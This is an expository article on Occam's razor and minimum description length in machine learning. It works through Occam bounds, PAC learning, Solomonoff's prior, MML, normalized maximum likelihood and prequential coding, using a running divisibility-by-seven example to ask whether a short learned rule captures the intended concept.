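# Occam's razor and minimum description length as tests of whether a learned rule captures the intended concept

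## What it means for a rule to capture a concept, and how its length is counted

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that account for the same facts. In machine learning, where a program works out a general rule from examples, researchers apply this advice by writing each candidate rule in an agreed code, counting the bits and preferring the shortest. The best-known version is the minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978.

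Counting a rule's length matters because a learner can score perfectly on the examples without finding the rule its teacher intended. It may instead have combined special cases that give the same answers. Researchers disagree about whether length can distinguish such a rule from the intended one.

### One set of labels, two rules

Suppose a teacher labels each number from 1 to 1,000 "yes" if 7 divides it and "no" otherwise. One learner outputs the rule "yes if 7 divides the number". Another outputs a list of the 142 numbers labelled "yes", from 7 to 994, with "no" as the answer for anything else. Both match all 1,000 labels. They first disagree at 1,001, which is 7 times 143 but gets a "no" from the list. From 1,001 to 2,000, the list gets all 143 multiples of 7 wrong, but about 86 per cent of its answers are still right because most numbers are not multiples of 7.

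A learner outputs a hypothesis, or rule, that gives an answer for every case, including cases the learner has never seen. Formulas, programs, decision trees and trained neural networks all count as hypotheses. The intended concept is the rule that the person who set the task had in mind, and it determines the right answer on unseen cases. A hypothesis captures the concept if it gives the same answer as the concept in every case, even if the two are worded differently. For example, "the remainder after division by 7 is zero" and "seven times some whole number" express the same concept.

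Except in small closed problems, nobody can check a learned rule on every case. Anyone judging the rule has to rely on either its answers to a further sample of cases or its text. The easiest property of the text to measure is its length.

### Counting the bits

The description length of a thing is the number of bits it takes to write it down in an agreed code. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the basic rule that naming one item out of M takes log₂ M bits. Naming one number out of 1,000 therefore takes about 10 bits, and naming all 142 yeses one by one takes about 1,420. Marking each of the 1,000 numbers yes or no takes only 1,000 bits. An even shorter method is to number every possible set of 142 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and give the serial number of the right set. There are roughly 2⁵⁸⁵ such sets, so the serial number takes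 about 585 bits. A code that ignores the pattern in the labels and treats all those sets alike cannot use fewer bits.

The rule's length depends on the description language, meaning the code or vocabulary in which people write rules and count their length. In a language with 32 symbols, each symbol takes five bits. The rule needs six symbols: "n", "mod" (the remainder after division), "7", "=", "0" and an end mark, which makes 30 bits. The length would be different in another language, but it would be far below 585 bits in any ordinary language for arithmetic.

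Whether the rule or the list is shorter also depends on the amount of data. The rule takes 30 bits however many labels it covers, while the list grows with them. Only two of the numbers from 1 to 20 are labeled yes. There are 190 possible pairs, so a code can identify the right one in under 8 bits, which makes the list shorter than the rule for those twenty labels. The two are equally long at about 56 numbers, and beyond that the rule's advantage keeps growing.

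The rule needs its end mark because whoever reads a string of bits must be able to tell where one item stops and the next begins. A prefix code guarantees this because no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's example writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. If c were 01 instead, 010 could mean either "a, b" or "c, a". The prefix requirement makes short codewords scarce. As Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, at most 2ᵏ rules can have a description of k bits or fewer. This scarcity is the basis of Occam bounds, theorems that limit a rule's error in terms of its description length and the number of examples it fits.

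### Exceptions and patches

Now suppose the teacher carelessly mislabels three numbers, marking 45 and 612 "yes" and 350 "no". The divisibility rule no longer fits every label, but it still helps describe them, because one can state the rule and then list the three exceptions. The rule takes 30 bits and each exception about 10, so the whole description takes about 60 bits, leaving aside the few bits that give the number of exceptions.

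A two-part code describes data by first stating a rule and then stating whatever the rule gets wrong or leaves open. Grünwald writes its total length as L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data once the hypothesis is known. MDL in its original form picks the hypothesis with the smallest total. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys several codes, of which the two-part code is the oldest. Later versions of MDL often replace it with refined codes that need not spell out a single rule.

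A learner can also move the exceptions into the rule itself, as in "n is not 350 and 7 divides n, or n is 45, or n is 612". A clause added only to get particular training cases right is a patch. In the 32-symbol language, the three patches here take 25 to 30 bits each. Even in the most efficient code, each would take about 10 bits, because a patch has to identify one number among 1,000. The options for the faulty labels compare as follows.

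| Description of the 1,000 labels | Bits for the rule | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility rule, exceptions named separately | 30 | about 30 | about 60 |
| Divisibility rule with three patches | about 60 to 115 | 0 | about 60 to 115 |
| List of every "yes" | about 587 | 0 | about 587 |
| No rule, one mark for each number | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A patch adds length because it has to specify a case, and it settles only that case, while the six symbols of the divisibility rule settle 997 cases. A hypothesis made only of patches is the same as a list of the cases.

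The careless teacher example also shows that matching the labels is different from capturing the concept. The plain rule captures the concept even though it misses three labels, while the patched rule matches every label but gives the wrong answer for 350.

### Programs and formulas

The most general description language is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. Grünwald illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line loop can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times. If the sequence comes from tossing a coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence, since the program can do little more than list the bits. One can measure a rule in the same way, by the length of the shortest program that computes its answers.

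No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest that produces the data would require ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run forever, with no general way to tell which. Any program that produces the data still gives an upper limit on the complexity. Changing the programming language also changes the complexity, by at most a constant that does not depend on the data, but Grünwald warns that with small samples, details of the syntax may decide which hypothesis is chosen.

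Practical work therefore uses narrower languages, in which length is easy to count. The usual measure for logical formulas is formula size, the number of nodes in the formula's syntax tree (papers often call it AST size, for abstract syntax tree). *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020), an introduction to the field that learns logical rules from examples, describes four people, of whom only Alice is happy. Alice builds Lego for a living and enjoys it. Bob builds Lego but does not enjoy it, Claire enjoys it but sells houses, and Dave sells houses and does not enjoy Lego. The learner's hypothesis is that a person is happy if they are a Lego builder and enjoy Lego. Its size is three, with one node for each condition and one for the "and". Adding a special case such as "or the person is Claire" would add two nodes.

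Yet "the person is Alice" also fits all four people, and its size is one. Four examples are too few to make up for the greater length of a general rule, just as twenty numbers were. This problem does not arise if the description language has no names for individuals, because the one-node formula cannot then be written.

Formula size is a rougher measure than bits because every node counts as one, whether its symbol is common or rare, but it allows comparison with a known answer. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) presents a benchmark in which language models see several small worlds of objects and relations, with some objects labelled, and must produce one formula that picks out the labelled objects in every world. In the simplest version, the labels come from a hidden formula, the planted rule. Batzoglou calls a correct answer bloated if it has over 25 more nodes than the planted rule. Bloat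 usually comes from splitting into cases, so a bloated formula resembles the list of 142 numbers.

Extra length is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a rule has missed the concept. The rule "Seven divides the number, and the number is even or odd" is longer than necessary, yet it captures divisibility by seven exactly. The planted rule isn't always the shortest formula for its concept either, and Batzoglou doesn't claim that it is.

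### Where the unseen cases come from

A more direct way to check a rule is to test it on cases the learner did not train on. The meaning of the result depends on where those cases come from. The test is in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training cases, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. The standard mathematical theory of learning deals with in-distribution tests. It assumes that all the examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution ("i.i.d."), and it measures a rule's true error on that same distribution (Sterkenburg, 2023, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*). Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare this to examining a student only on "types of problems that were covered in class".

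Suppose the teacher shows the learner 500 numbers, picked at random between 1 and 1,000, and keeps the other 500 for the test. A rule that only lists the multiples of 7 among the numbers shown does badly, because it misses all the multiples of 7 in the test, about 71 of them. The rule "yes if 7 divides the number and the number is at most 1,000" passes without an error. It fails at 1,001, which is also a multiple of 7, but no test case from the original range would reveal the fault.

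Length would at least count against that rule, because its extra clause adds bits. Length helps less in an example from Aaronson and colleagues. A neural network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and in every training photograph the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network might have learned the intended distinction, or it might have learned a rule that gives the intended answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. The two rules fit the training photographs perfectly and disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel, yet a network can represent them almost equally easily.

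A shorter rule can fit the examples and still be wrong. Suppose the teacher's only examples of "no" are 1 to 6, 8 and 9, and the examples of "yes" are 14, 21, 28 and further multiples of 7. "Yes if the number is greater than 9" fits them all. In the 32-symbol language it takes four symbols including the end mark, or 20 bits, against 30 for the intended rule, but it wrongly answers "yes" for 10. Such a rule is a shortcut, which *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) defines in the usual way as a pattern that a model can exploit to fit the training distribution but that is unreliable on an unseen one. Shortcuts are usually simpler than the intended concept, so they are a particular hazard for a learner with a simplicity bias, a tendency to settle on simple rules among those that fit. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) attributes both good results in distribution and systematic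 failures out of distribution to that bias.

"Held-out" cases are ones the learner did not train on, whatever their source. The term therefore covers both kinds of test, though it often refers only to the in-distribution kind. Batzoglou's held-out worlds, for instance, come from the same random generator as the worlds the models saw. A formula that does well on them has passed a real test, which a list of special cases would usually fail, but the result does not show how well the formula would do on worlds of another kind. Yang and colleagues ran both tests, one on fresh samples from the training generator and the other on computations longer than any in training.

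### Two readings of Occam's razor

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos separated two claims that both go by the name of Occam's razor. The first is that if two rules generalise equally well, the simpler one is preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that if two rules fit the training data equally well, the simpler one can be expected to generalise better. Domingos accepted the first, which amounts to a preference for rules that people can understand, but denied that the second always holds.

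Only the prediction is at issue here. Someone who keeps the divisibility rule because it is easier to remember than 142 numbers is acting on the preference, while someone who uses it to classify 1,001 because it is short is relying on the prediction. Abu-Mostafa makes the same distinction in lecture slides on machine learning, writing "Better doesn't mean more elegant!" Better means better performance on data outside the sample.

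Grünwald replies to critics such as Domingos that MDL is a strategy of choosing simple models while data are scarce, not a claim that simple rules are more likely to be true. On his view, a strategy can be clever or stupid but cannot be false. But this strategy is clever only where the rules it selects do well on new cases, and that has to be shown for the kind of new case that matters.

Blumer and colleagues argued in 1987 that a short rule that fits the examples will probably predict new ones, because there are so few short rules that one is unlikely to fit by luck. Sterkenburg objects that "short" has no fixed meaning for a single rule, since any rule that is short in one language is long in some other language that somebody could design. Yang and colleagues accept the 1987 argument for new cases from the same source as the training examples, but argue that beyond that source the shortest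 rule that fits may well be a shortcut, which a learner will choose over the intended concept because it is shorter.

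## The case for short rules: few of them can fit by luck

The main argument for trusting short rules is that there are too few of them for one to fit many examples by luck. A theorem with a short proof makes this precise.

### Why bad rules rarely fit

Suppose the teacher draws n examples independently from some source of cases. A rule's error is the share of cases from that source that it gets wrong, and a rule is bad if its error is above some limit ε. A bad rule gets any one example right with probability below 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent, these probabilities multiply, so its chance of getting all n right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 examples, a rule with an error of 2.4 per cent has about one chance in 35 billion of fitting them all.

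But a learner has many rules to choose from, and any of the bad ones could fit by luck. The chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of their separate chances. In a prefix code, at most 2ᵏ rules are k bits or shorter, so the sum is at most 2ᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ. For 30 bits, that is about a billion rules with one chance in 35 billion each, or about 3 per cent in total.

To get a limit on the error, choose a small probability δ of being misled and find the ε that brings the sum down to δ. Since (1 − ε)ⁿ is never more than exp(−εn), it is enough to solve 2ᵏ exp(−εn) = δ. The solution is the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, any rule of up to k bits that fits all n examples has

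error ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

In this form, someone has to choose k before seeing the data. Yang and colleagues' proof avoids this by setting a separate limit for each rule based on its length. A k-bit rule then has at most a δ × 2⁻ᵏ chance of fitting the examples while exceeding its limit. In a prefix code, the values of 2⁻ᵏ for all the rules add up to at most 1, so these chances add up to at most δ, and the bound holds for rules of every length at once.

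For δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows.

| Length of the rule | Highest error after 1,000 examples | Highest error after 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| 100 bits | 7.2% | 0.72% |
| 300 bits | 21% | 2.1% |
| 600 bits | 42% | 4.2% |

The 30-bit rule could be the test for divisibility by 7, and the 600-bit rule a list of cases. The list's error limit of 42 per cent is useless for this task, because a rule that always answers "no" is wrong on only 14 per cent of numbers. But the list's actual error may be much lower than its limit. If the teacher draws 1,000 numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, with repeats allowed, a list of the multiples of 7 drawn will miss about 52 of the 142 in that range, an error of about 5 per cent. So although the bound gives an assurance about short rules, it does not show that long ones are bad.

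If a learner always finds the shortest rule that fits, its rule cannot be longer than the intended concept, since the concept fits too. The bound therefore holds with the concept's length in place of k, even though the learner is not given the concept. If the concept takes 30 bits, about 2,400 examples are enough for an error of 1 per cent. A richer description language loosens the bound only slightly. Yang and colleagues point out that a class with a million times as many rules adds only about 20 bits, which raises the limit on the error by 1.4 percentage points at 1,000 examples.

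If the rule disagrees with some of the labels, as with the careless teacher, a weaker bound applies. It limits the gap between the rule's error on the examples and its true error, and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n.

### Occam algorithms

*Occam's razor* (Blumer and colleagues, 1987) connected this argument to a definition of learning that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. Under Valiant's definition, an algorithm learns a class of concepts if it will probably find an approximately correct rule, whatever source the examples come from. Researchers call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". The "probably" corresponds to δ and the "approximately" to ε. Blumer and colleagues also required the algorithm to be fast, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the task.

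Finding the shortest rule that fits is often slow. For some kinds of Boolean formula the search is NP-hard, so no fast method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Blumer and colleagues proved that a nearly shortest rule is good enough. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) restates the definition of an Occam algorithm as a fast algorithm that always returns a rule that fits its n examples and has a length of at most sᶜnᵅ. Here s is the length of the intended concept, and c and α are constants with c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1.

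Because α is below 1, the rule must grow more slowly than the data. Kearns and Vazirani explain why this is required in the *Occam's Razor* chapter of their 1994 textbook on learning theory. A table of the examples always fits them, but its length grows in proportion to their number, and nobody would expect it to predict new ones.

The same chapter describes an Occam algorithm for concepts that require several conditions to hold at once. Suppose each case has 1,000 yes-or-no attributes and the concept depends on three of them. The algorithm first collects every condition that holds in all the "yes" examples. It then repeatedly picks the one that rules out the most remaining "no" examples, until none are left. With 10,000 examples it needs at most about 28 conditions. Each takes 11 bits to name, so the whole rule takes about 310 bits, and the bound limits its error to about 2 per cent. Most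 of those 28 conditions may have nothing to do with the concept, so a rule can satisfy the theorem without stating the concept its teacher had in mind.

*Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2021) applies the definition to solvers that write programs from input-output examples. In one illustration, the intended program adds 1 to one of three inputs, x, y or z, with conditions that determine which. Eusolver, a well-known solver, looks for small pieces of program that together cover the examples. If constants are available, it covers nine examples with the numbers from −1 to 5 instead of x + 1, y + 1 and z + 1. Each piece is short, but the number of pieces grows with the number of examples, as the number of patches does. The paper proves that Eusolver is not an Occam algorithm.

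Their own solver, PolyGen, also limits the number of pieces. In an extreme case, finding the largest sum of a run of consecutive numbers, it reached the correct program from 10 examples, while Eusolver needed 393. On problems that all the solvers managed, Eusolver and a related solver needed 1.12 to 2.42 times as many examples as PolyGen. The comparison with Esolver is more relevant to Blumer's theorem because Esolver always returns the smallest program. PolyGen needed almost the same number of examples as Esolver and solved more than nine times as many problems. In this domain, giving up the search for the very shortest program reduced accuracy only slightly.

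### Solomonoff's prior

The Occam bound concerns a learner that settles on one rule. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed using every possible rule together, weighting each by its length. His method treats each rule as a program in a general-purpose language and gives it a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next item of a sequence, the learner keeps only the programs whose output matches the items so far. The probability of each possible next item is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print it.

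If some program of k bits prints the true sequence, this method will give the actual next item a probability of one half or less at most k times, however long the sequence runs. Each time this happens, the remaining weight falls by at least half. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and it never falls below 2⁻ᵏ because the k-bit program never disagrees with the data. Solomonoff later proved a similar result for sequences with a random element, provided that some program can calculate the true probabilities.

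Suppose a 100-bit program labels the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on by testing each for divisibility by 7. After 1,000 labels, a program that stores the list of multiples so far and outputs "no" for every later number also fits the data, but it is nearly 500 bits longer, so its weight is negligible. A program that tests for divisibility up to 1,000 and then switches to "no" has more weight. If the switch adds 20 bits, that program's weight is about a millionth of the original's.

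Nobody can do the full calculation, for the same reason that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The weights also depend on the programming language. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite Sven Neth's argument that these two problems make each other worse. Real predictions require a computable approximation, but the usual answer to the problem of language dependence works only for the uncomputable ideal.

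### Would any short list do?

The proof of the Occam bound depends only on how many rules there are, not on how simple they are. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, illustrates this by numbering all possible rules in some standard order and keeping only those whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no greater than the number of examples, n. For 1,000 examples there are 168 such rules, and nearly all are gigantic. The fourth, for m = 7, has a serial number more than two million bits long. Yet if one of the 168 fits all 1,000 examples, the same sum of chances limits its error to about 0.8 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for a 30-bit rule.

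Judea Pearl had noticed the problem by 1978, when he wrote of similar results that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis" (quoted in Sterkenburg). Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proved a theorem that supports the objection. Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm considers as many rules as an Occam algorithm does, but takes the most complex ones available. It has the same kind of guarantee, so if Blumer's theorem supports simplicity, Herrmann's supports complexity. The same objection applies to Solomonoff's guarantee, because its proof works for any weights that add up to no more than 1, including weights that favour long programs.

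Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that a short list of rules is not enough, because at least one rule on it must also fit. An Occam algorithm's list always includes one that fits, because the algorithm allows rules at least as long as the intended concept. A learner that does not know the concept's length can start with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until one fits. It cannot start with the longest, because most languages have no longest rule.

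Herrmann avoids that difficulty by considering finite sets of rules, but a list of the most complex ones may leave out the concept. If the list is long enough to be sure of including it, the bound requires too many examples to be useful. Ten yes-or-no attributes, for example, give 1,024 possible cases and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label them. A learner that had to allow for nearly all these labellings would need more than 14,000 examples before the bound guaranteed an error below 5 per cent.

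Shalizi, who later commented on the exchange, thinks it unfair to call Herrmann's algorithms ill-defined. Like Occam algorithms, they depend on how one chooses to represent the rules. In any case, Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept Herrmann's conclusion that the theorem gives no reason to think simple rules more credible. They defend Occam algorithms as a practical way to search when little is known about the concept, and they suspect that the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor were mostly rhetorical.

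Herrmann had also complained that the theorem runs only from Occam algorithms to learning. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) strengthened it. If a class is PAC learnable, and a rule in it stays in the class after a list of exceptions is attached, then some Occam algorithm can learn the class. This shows that Occam algorithms are widely available, but not that they are better than other learners.

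The reply about fitting is a good one, but it makes the argument depend on short rules fitting more often than the rules on Shalizi's list. That list is useless in practice because none of its 168 rules is likely to fit anything, and the theorem gives no general reason to expect better of short rules. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 different cases, and rules of up to 30 bits can produce at most 2³⁰ of them. Short rules fit as often as they do because of the tasks people set and the world they live in. Keinath-Esmail and Louis ask the same question in the end, "why is the data that we care about so simple?"

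### Simplicity as a means to a guarantee

Sterkenburg agrees that the simplicity in these theorems belongs to a whole class of rules and not to any single rule, but argues that it still supports a form of Occam's razor. This simplicity is measured by the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines across a plane have a VC dimension of three, because they can separate three well-placed points in all eight ways, but no four points can be separated in every way. Only if the dimension is finite can enough examples guarantee that every rule's error on them is close to its true error. Someone who wants this guarantee must therefore choose a class with finite dimension, whether or not the world is simple.

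Taken to its extreme, that advice would lead to a class with one rule and nothing to learn. Prior knowledge has to prevent this, but there often isn't enough of it to justify a small class. In 2026 Sterkenburg extended the argument to regularization, the common practice of scoring a rule by its fit and a penalty for complexity. The designer arranges a large class into a sequence of smaller ones, from simple to complex, and penalizes each rule according to the simplest class that contains it.

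The justification borrows the idea of luckiness from Grünwald's work on MDL. Suppose a code gives every rule 600 bits, so that the limit after 1,000 examples is 41.9 per cent for all of them. Giving a billion favourite rules 31-bit codewords instead adds one bit to the codeword of every other rule. The limit then drops to 2.4 per cent if a favourite fits, and rises to 42.0 per cent if none does. Because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, choosing favourites is sensible even for someone who doubts that any of them will fit. The learner can also see whether a favourite fitted, and so knows whether the choice helped.

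This argument answers the objection that a preference for simplicity must assume a simple world. It does not show that the length of an individual rule matters in itself, since the billion favoured rules could be any rules. But the designer must choose them before seeing the data, because afterwards anyone could invent a language in which a list of 142 numbers has a one-bit name.

The 95 per cent in the bound describes how often the method avoids accepting an inaccurate rule over many draws of examples, not the chance that one particular rule is accurate. If no short rule were accurate for some task, short rules would rarely fit its examples, but any that did would fit by luck. To conclude that a short rule that fits is probably accurate, one also has to believe that an accurate short rule was reasonably likely to exist.

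Within those limits the bound is useful, especially when every example has been used for training. Length matters much less when fresh examples are available for testing. If a rule was fixed before the test, it is the only candidate, so the term for the number of rules disappears from the bound. If it gets all 1,000 fresh cases right, its error rate is at most 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whether the rule is 30 bits long or 600.

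### The same source for training and test

All these limits on error assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. The proof uses this assumption at its first step, where it treats a rule's error on new cases as its chance of failing on each training example. Mistakes on cases the source never produces don't add to a rule's error, so the divisibility rule that stops at 1,000 has zero error if the source produces no larger numbers.

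Solomonoff's guarantee does not need independent examples, but it assumes that one program generates the whole sequence, including the part still to come. It also limits how many predictions are bad but not when they occur, so the 1,001st prediction may be one of them.

The assumption of a single source is more realistic for some tasks than for others. Sterkenburg cites Grünwald's view that it "may actually be quite realistic in some situations" and notes that others are more sceptical. It is reasonable for a factory camera that inspects the same product every day, but much less reasonable for a language model that has to solve longer problems than any in its training. As Yang and colleagues observe, two rules that disagree on cases from other sources can still have similar guarantees, so the bound cannot show which is the intended concept.

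## Minimum description length: how it charges for exceptions and where it breaks down

The Occam bound limits the error of a rule that a learner has already chosen, while the minimum description length principle is a method for choosing one. It works even when no short rule fits every label, because it counts the bits needed to specify a rule's mistakes as well as the bits needed to state the rule.

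### When a clause pays for itself

Two-part MDL minimizes the sum of L(H), the bits needed to encode the rule, and L(D|H), the bits needed to encode whatever the rule gets wrong. Adding a clause to the rule raises L(H) by the length of the clause and lowers L(D|H) by the bits needed to encode the exceptions that the clause removes. MDL therefore leaves out any clause that adds more bits to L(H) than it removes from L(D|H).

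Adding "or n = 45" to the rule to fit the careless teacher's mistake takes 25 bits, while listing 45 as an exception takes about 10, so MDL selects the rule without the addition.

Suppose the teacher has a second condition in mind and says "yes" only to multiples of 7 that do not end in 0. The plain divisibility rule then gets 14 numbers wrong, from 70 to 980, and listing them takes about 140 bits. The clause "and n mod 10 ≠ 0" takes seven symbols, or 35 bits, and removes all 14 exceptions, so MDL accepts it.

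If the learner has seen only the numbers up to 300, there are four exceptions, which take about 33 bits to list. The clause takes more bits than that, so MDL leaves it out and treats a real part of the concept as noise. Once the learner sees the fifth exception, at 350, the clause is shorter than the list. MDL measures how many cases a clause settles for its length, so with few examples it can fail to distinguish a genuine condition from a patch.

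### Code lengths as probabilities

In a prefix code, we can treat 2⁻ᵏ as the probability of a k-bit codeword, because these values add up to at most 1 over all the codewords. Conversely, for any set of probabilities there is a prefix code that encodes an item of probability p in −log₂ p bits, to within one bit. For example, an item with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits.

With an assumed error rate, a yes-or-no rule gives probabilities for the labels. If that rate is 3 in 1,000, encoding each label the rule gets right takes 0.004 bits, and encoding each label it gets wrong takes 8.4 bits. For 1,000 labels with three mistakes, the total is 29.5 bits, about as many as listing the exceptions takes.

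Bayes' rule makes the probability of a hypothesis H, given data D, proportional to P(H) × P(D|H). If the prior probability P(H) is 2^(−L(H)), taking negative base-2 logarithms turns this product into L(H) + L(D|H), the length of the two-part code in bits. The hypothesis with the shortest code is therefore also the most probable. Each bit saved doubles a hypothesis's probability relative to a rival, so a description 20 bits shorter makes it about a million times more probable.

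Rissanen rejected this reading because he thought the notion of a "true model" was misguided, and without a true model the probability has nothing to refer to. Grünwald and Roos keep a milder version of the objection, in line with Grünwald's view of MDL as a strategy for scarce data. A Bayesian who gives short codewords to rules that use few measurements believes that few measurements matter. An MDL user who does the same may think that most measurements matter a little, but hope that a few will predict well enough.

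The disagreement affects what we can conclude when a short rule compresses the data best. On the Bayesian reading, the rule is probably the right one, provided the code reflected sensible prior beliefs. On Rissanen's reading, the rule has only given the best compression so far, which is weaker evidence that it captures the intended concept.

### From message length to normalized maximum likelihood

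Chris Wallace and David Boulton published a similar method, called minimum message length (MML), in 1968, ten years before Rissanen. They used it to sort unlabelled cases into classes and to decide how many classes there should be. Supporters of MML accept the Bayesian reading. Wallace and Dowe (2000), in *MML clustering of multi-state, Poisson, von Mises circular and Gaussian distributions*, call it "an invariant Bayesian point estimation technique". "Invariant" means that the answer does not depend on the scale of measurement, such as whether one records a cube's side or its volume.

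An MML message states every adjustable number in the hypothesis, and much of the skill lies in choosing the precision. If a coin lands heads 510 times in 1,000 tosses, stating its bias to ten decimal places wastes bits, but stating it too coarsely lengthens the encoding of the tosses. The best step size shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses, so stating the bias takes about half of log₂ n bits, or 5 bits for 1,000 tosses. Rissanen's two-part code of 1978 also restricts such numbers to a grid. Grünwald and Roos show that, for well-behaved families of distributions, all the main versions of MDL add about the same number of bits for each adjustable number, apart from a constant.

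Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) does not use the grid. It starts with the probability that each possible data set gets from the member of the class that fits it best. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because the best-fitting member varies between data sets, so NML divides each probability by the total. The logarithm of the total is the complexity of the class.

If a class contains coins of every bias, a different coin may best fit each result of two tosses. The best-fitting coin gives two heads a probability of 1, two tails a probability of 1, and each of the two mixed results a probability of 1/4. These probabilities add up to 2.5, so the complexity of the class is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. A class that contains only the fair coin gives each of the four results a probability of 1/4, so its total is 1 and its complexity is zero.

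Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) can be used to compare a fair coin with the larger class of coins of any bias. For 1,000 tosses, the larger class has a complexity of 5.3 bits. If 510 tosses land heads, the best-fitting coin encodes the full sequence in 999.7 bits, and adding the complexity gives 1,005. The fair coin needs 1,000 bits, so MDL selects it. If 550 land heads, the larger class needs 998 bits in total, so MDL selects a biased coin instead. Among all codes, NML has the smallest worst-case excess length over the best fit chosen after seeing the data.

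When rules give definite answers, the best-fitting rule assigns probability 1 to any labelling that some rule in the class can produce, so the normalizing sum in NML counts those labellings. The count doesn't depend on how the individual rules are worded. This removes an arbitrary choice, but it also means that NML measures the complexity of a class of rules, not of a particular formula.

Wallace and Dowe argue in *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* that the lengths given by a shortened two-part code of Rissanen's are valid for choosing between classes, but not for choosing a single member of the chosen class. Judging one particular formula by its length therefore requires the plain two-part code.

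### Predicting each label in turn

The prequential code, which Rissanen and Philip Dawid developed in 1984, encodes the labels without encoding a rule. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain it with two people, Alice, who has a list of cases with their labels, and Bob, who has only the cases. Both run the same learner. Before each label is sent, the learner predicts it from the labels Bob already has, and Alice then sends the true label in a code based on that prediction. A label to which the learner gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Both then add the new label to the training examples and go on to the next.

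Suppose the rule is "yes if d divides the number" for some d from 2 to 9. A learner starts with these eight rules as equally likely and drops any rule that misclassifies a number. The true d is 7, and the numbers come in order.

| Number | True label | Rules left before the label | Share of them that predict it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 8 | 8/8 | 0 |
| 2 | no | 8 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
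| 3 | no | 7 | 6/7 | 0.22 |
| 4 | no | 6 | 5/6 | 0.26 |
| 5 | no | 5 | 4/5 | 0.32 |
| 6 | no | 4 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 7 | yes | 3 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 8 and above | either | 1 | 1/1 | 0 |

The code lengths add up to 3 bits, the number needed to name one rule out of eight. Each code length is the logarithm of the factor by which the list of rules shrinks, so the total is the same whatever steps reduce the list from eight rules to one. Bob ends up with the rule even though Alice never sent it.

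If we plot the number of bits needed to encode each label against the number of labels seen, the area under the curve is the total message length. Here the curve falls to zero, so the whole area measures the rule's complexity. If the teacher had flipped a random tenth of the labels, even a learner that knew the rule would need 0.47 bits per label, or 469 bits for 1,000 labels. Those bits encode the noise and make up the area below the curve's final level. The area above that level is the extra bits needed before the learner found the rule, so it measures the rule's complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* describes a simple model as one that is "learned *quickly*".

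Patches cannot shorten a message of this kind. By the time a learner adds "or n = 45" to its rule, Alice has already used bits to send the label of 45, and the patch does not help predict the label of 46. If a learner only lists the multiples of 7 it has met, and otherwise gives "yes" a probability of about one in seven, Alice needs about 0.59 bits per label for as long as it runs. After 1,000 numbers she has sent about 590 bits, roughly as many as it takes to send the whole list.

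The area above the final level can also mislead for such a learner. The learner's curve never falls, so this area is almost zero, and its list looks like a very simple rule in very noisy data. Yang, Shi and colleagues use a slightly different measure, regret, which is the length of the prequential message minus the code length of the same labels under the finished model. The finished list gets every past label right, so its regret is the full 590 bits.

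Prequential coding is an attractive way to estimate the complexity of neural networks, which have no short text to measure. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier argued in 2018 that the prequential message must contain the trained network, since the receiver can reconstruct it. Yang, Shi and colleagues point out that this was only an intuition, because every bit of the message encodes a label and none encodes the network. For networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, they proved that the regret is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained network, in a code based on how often the training procedure produces each network. From this they derived a limit on the error on new cases. On the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret correlated with the actual generalization error at above 0.9.

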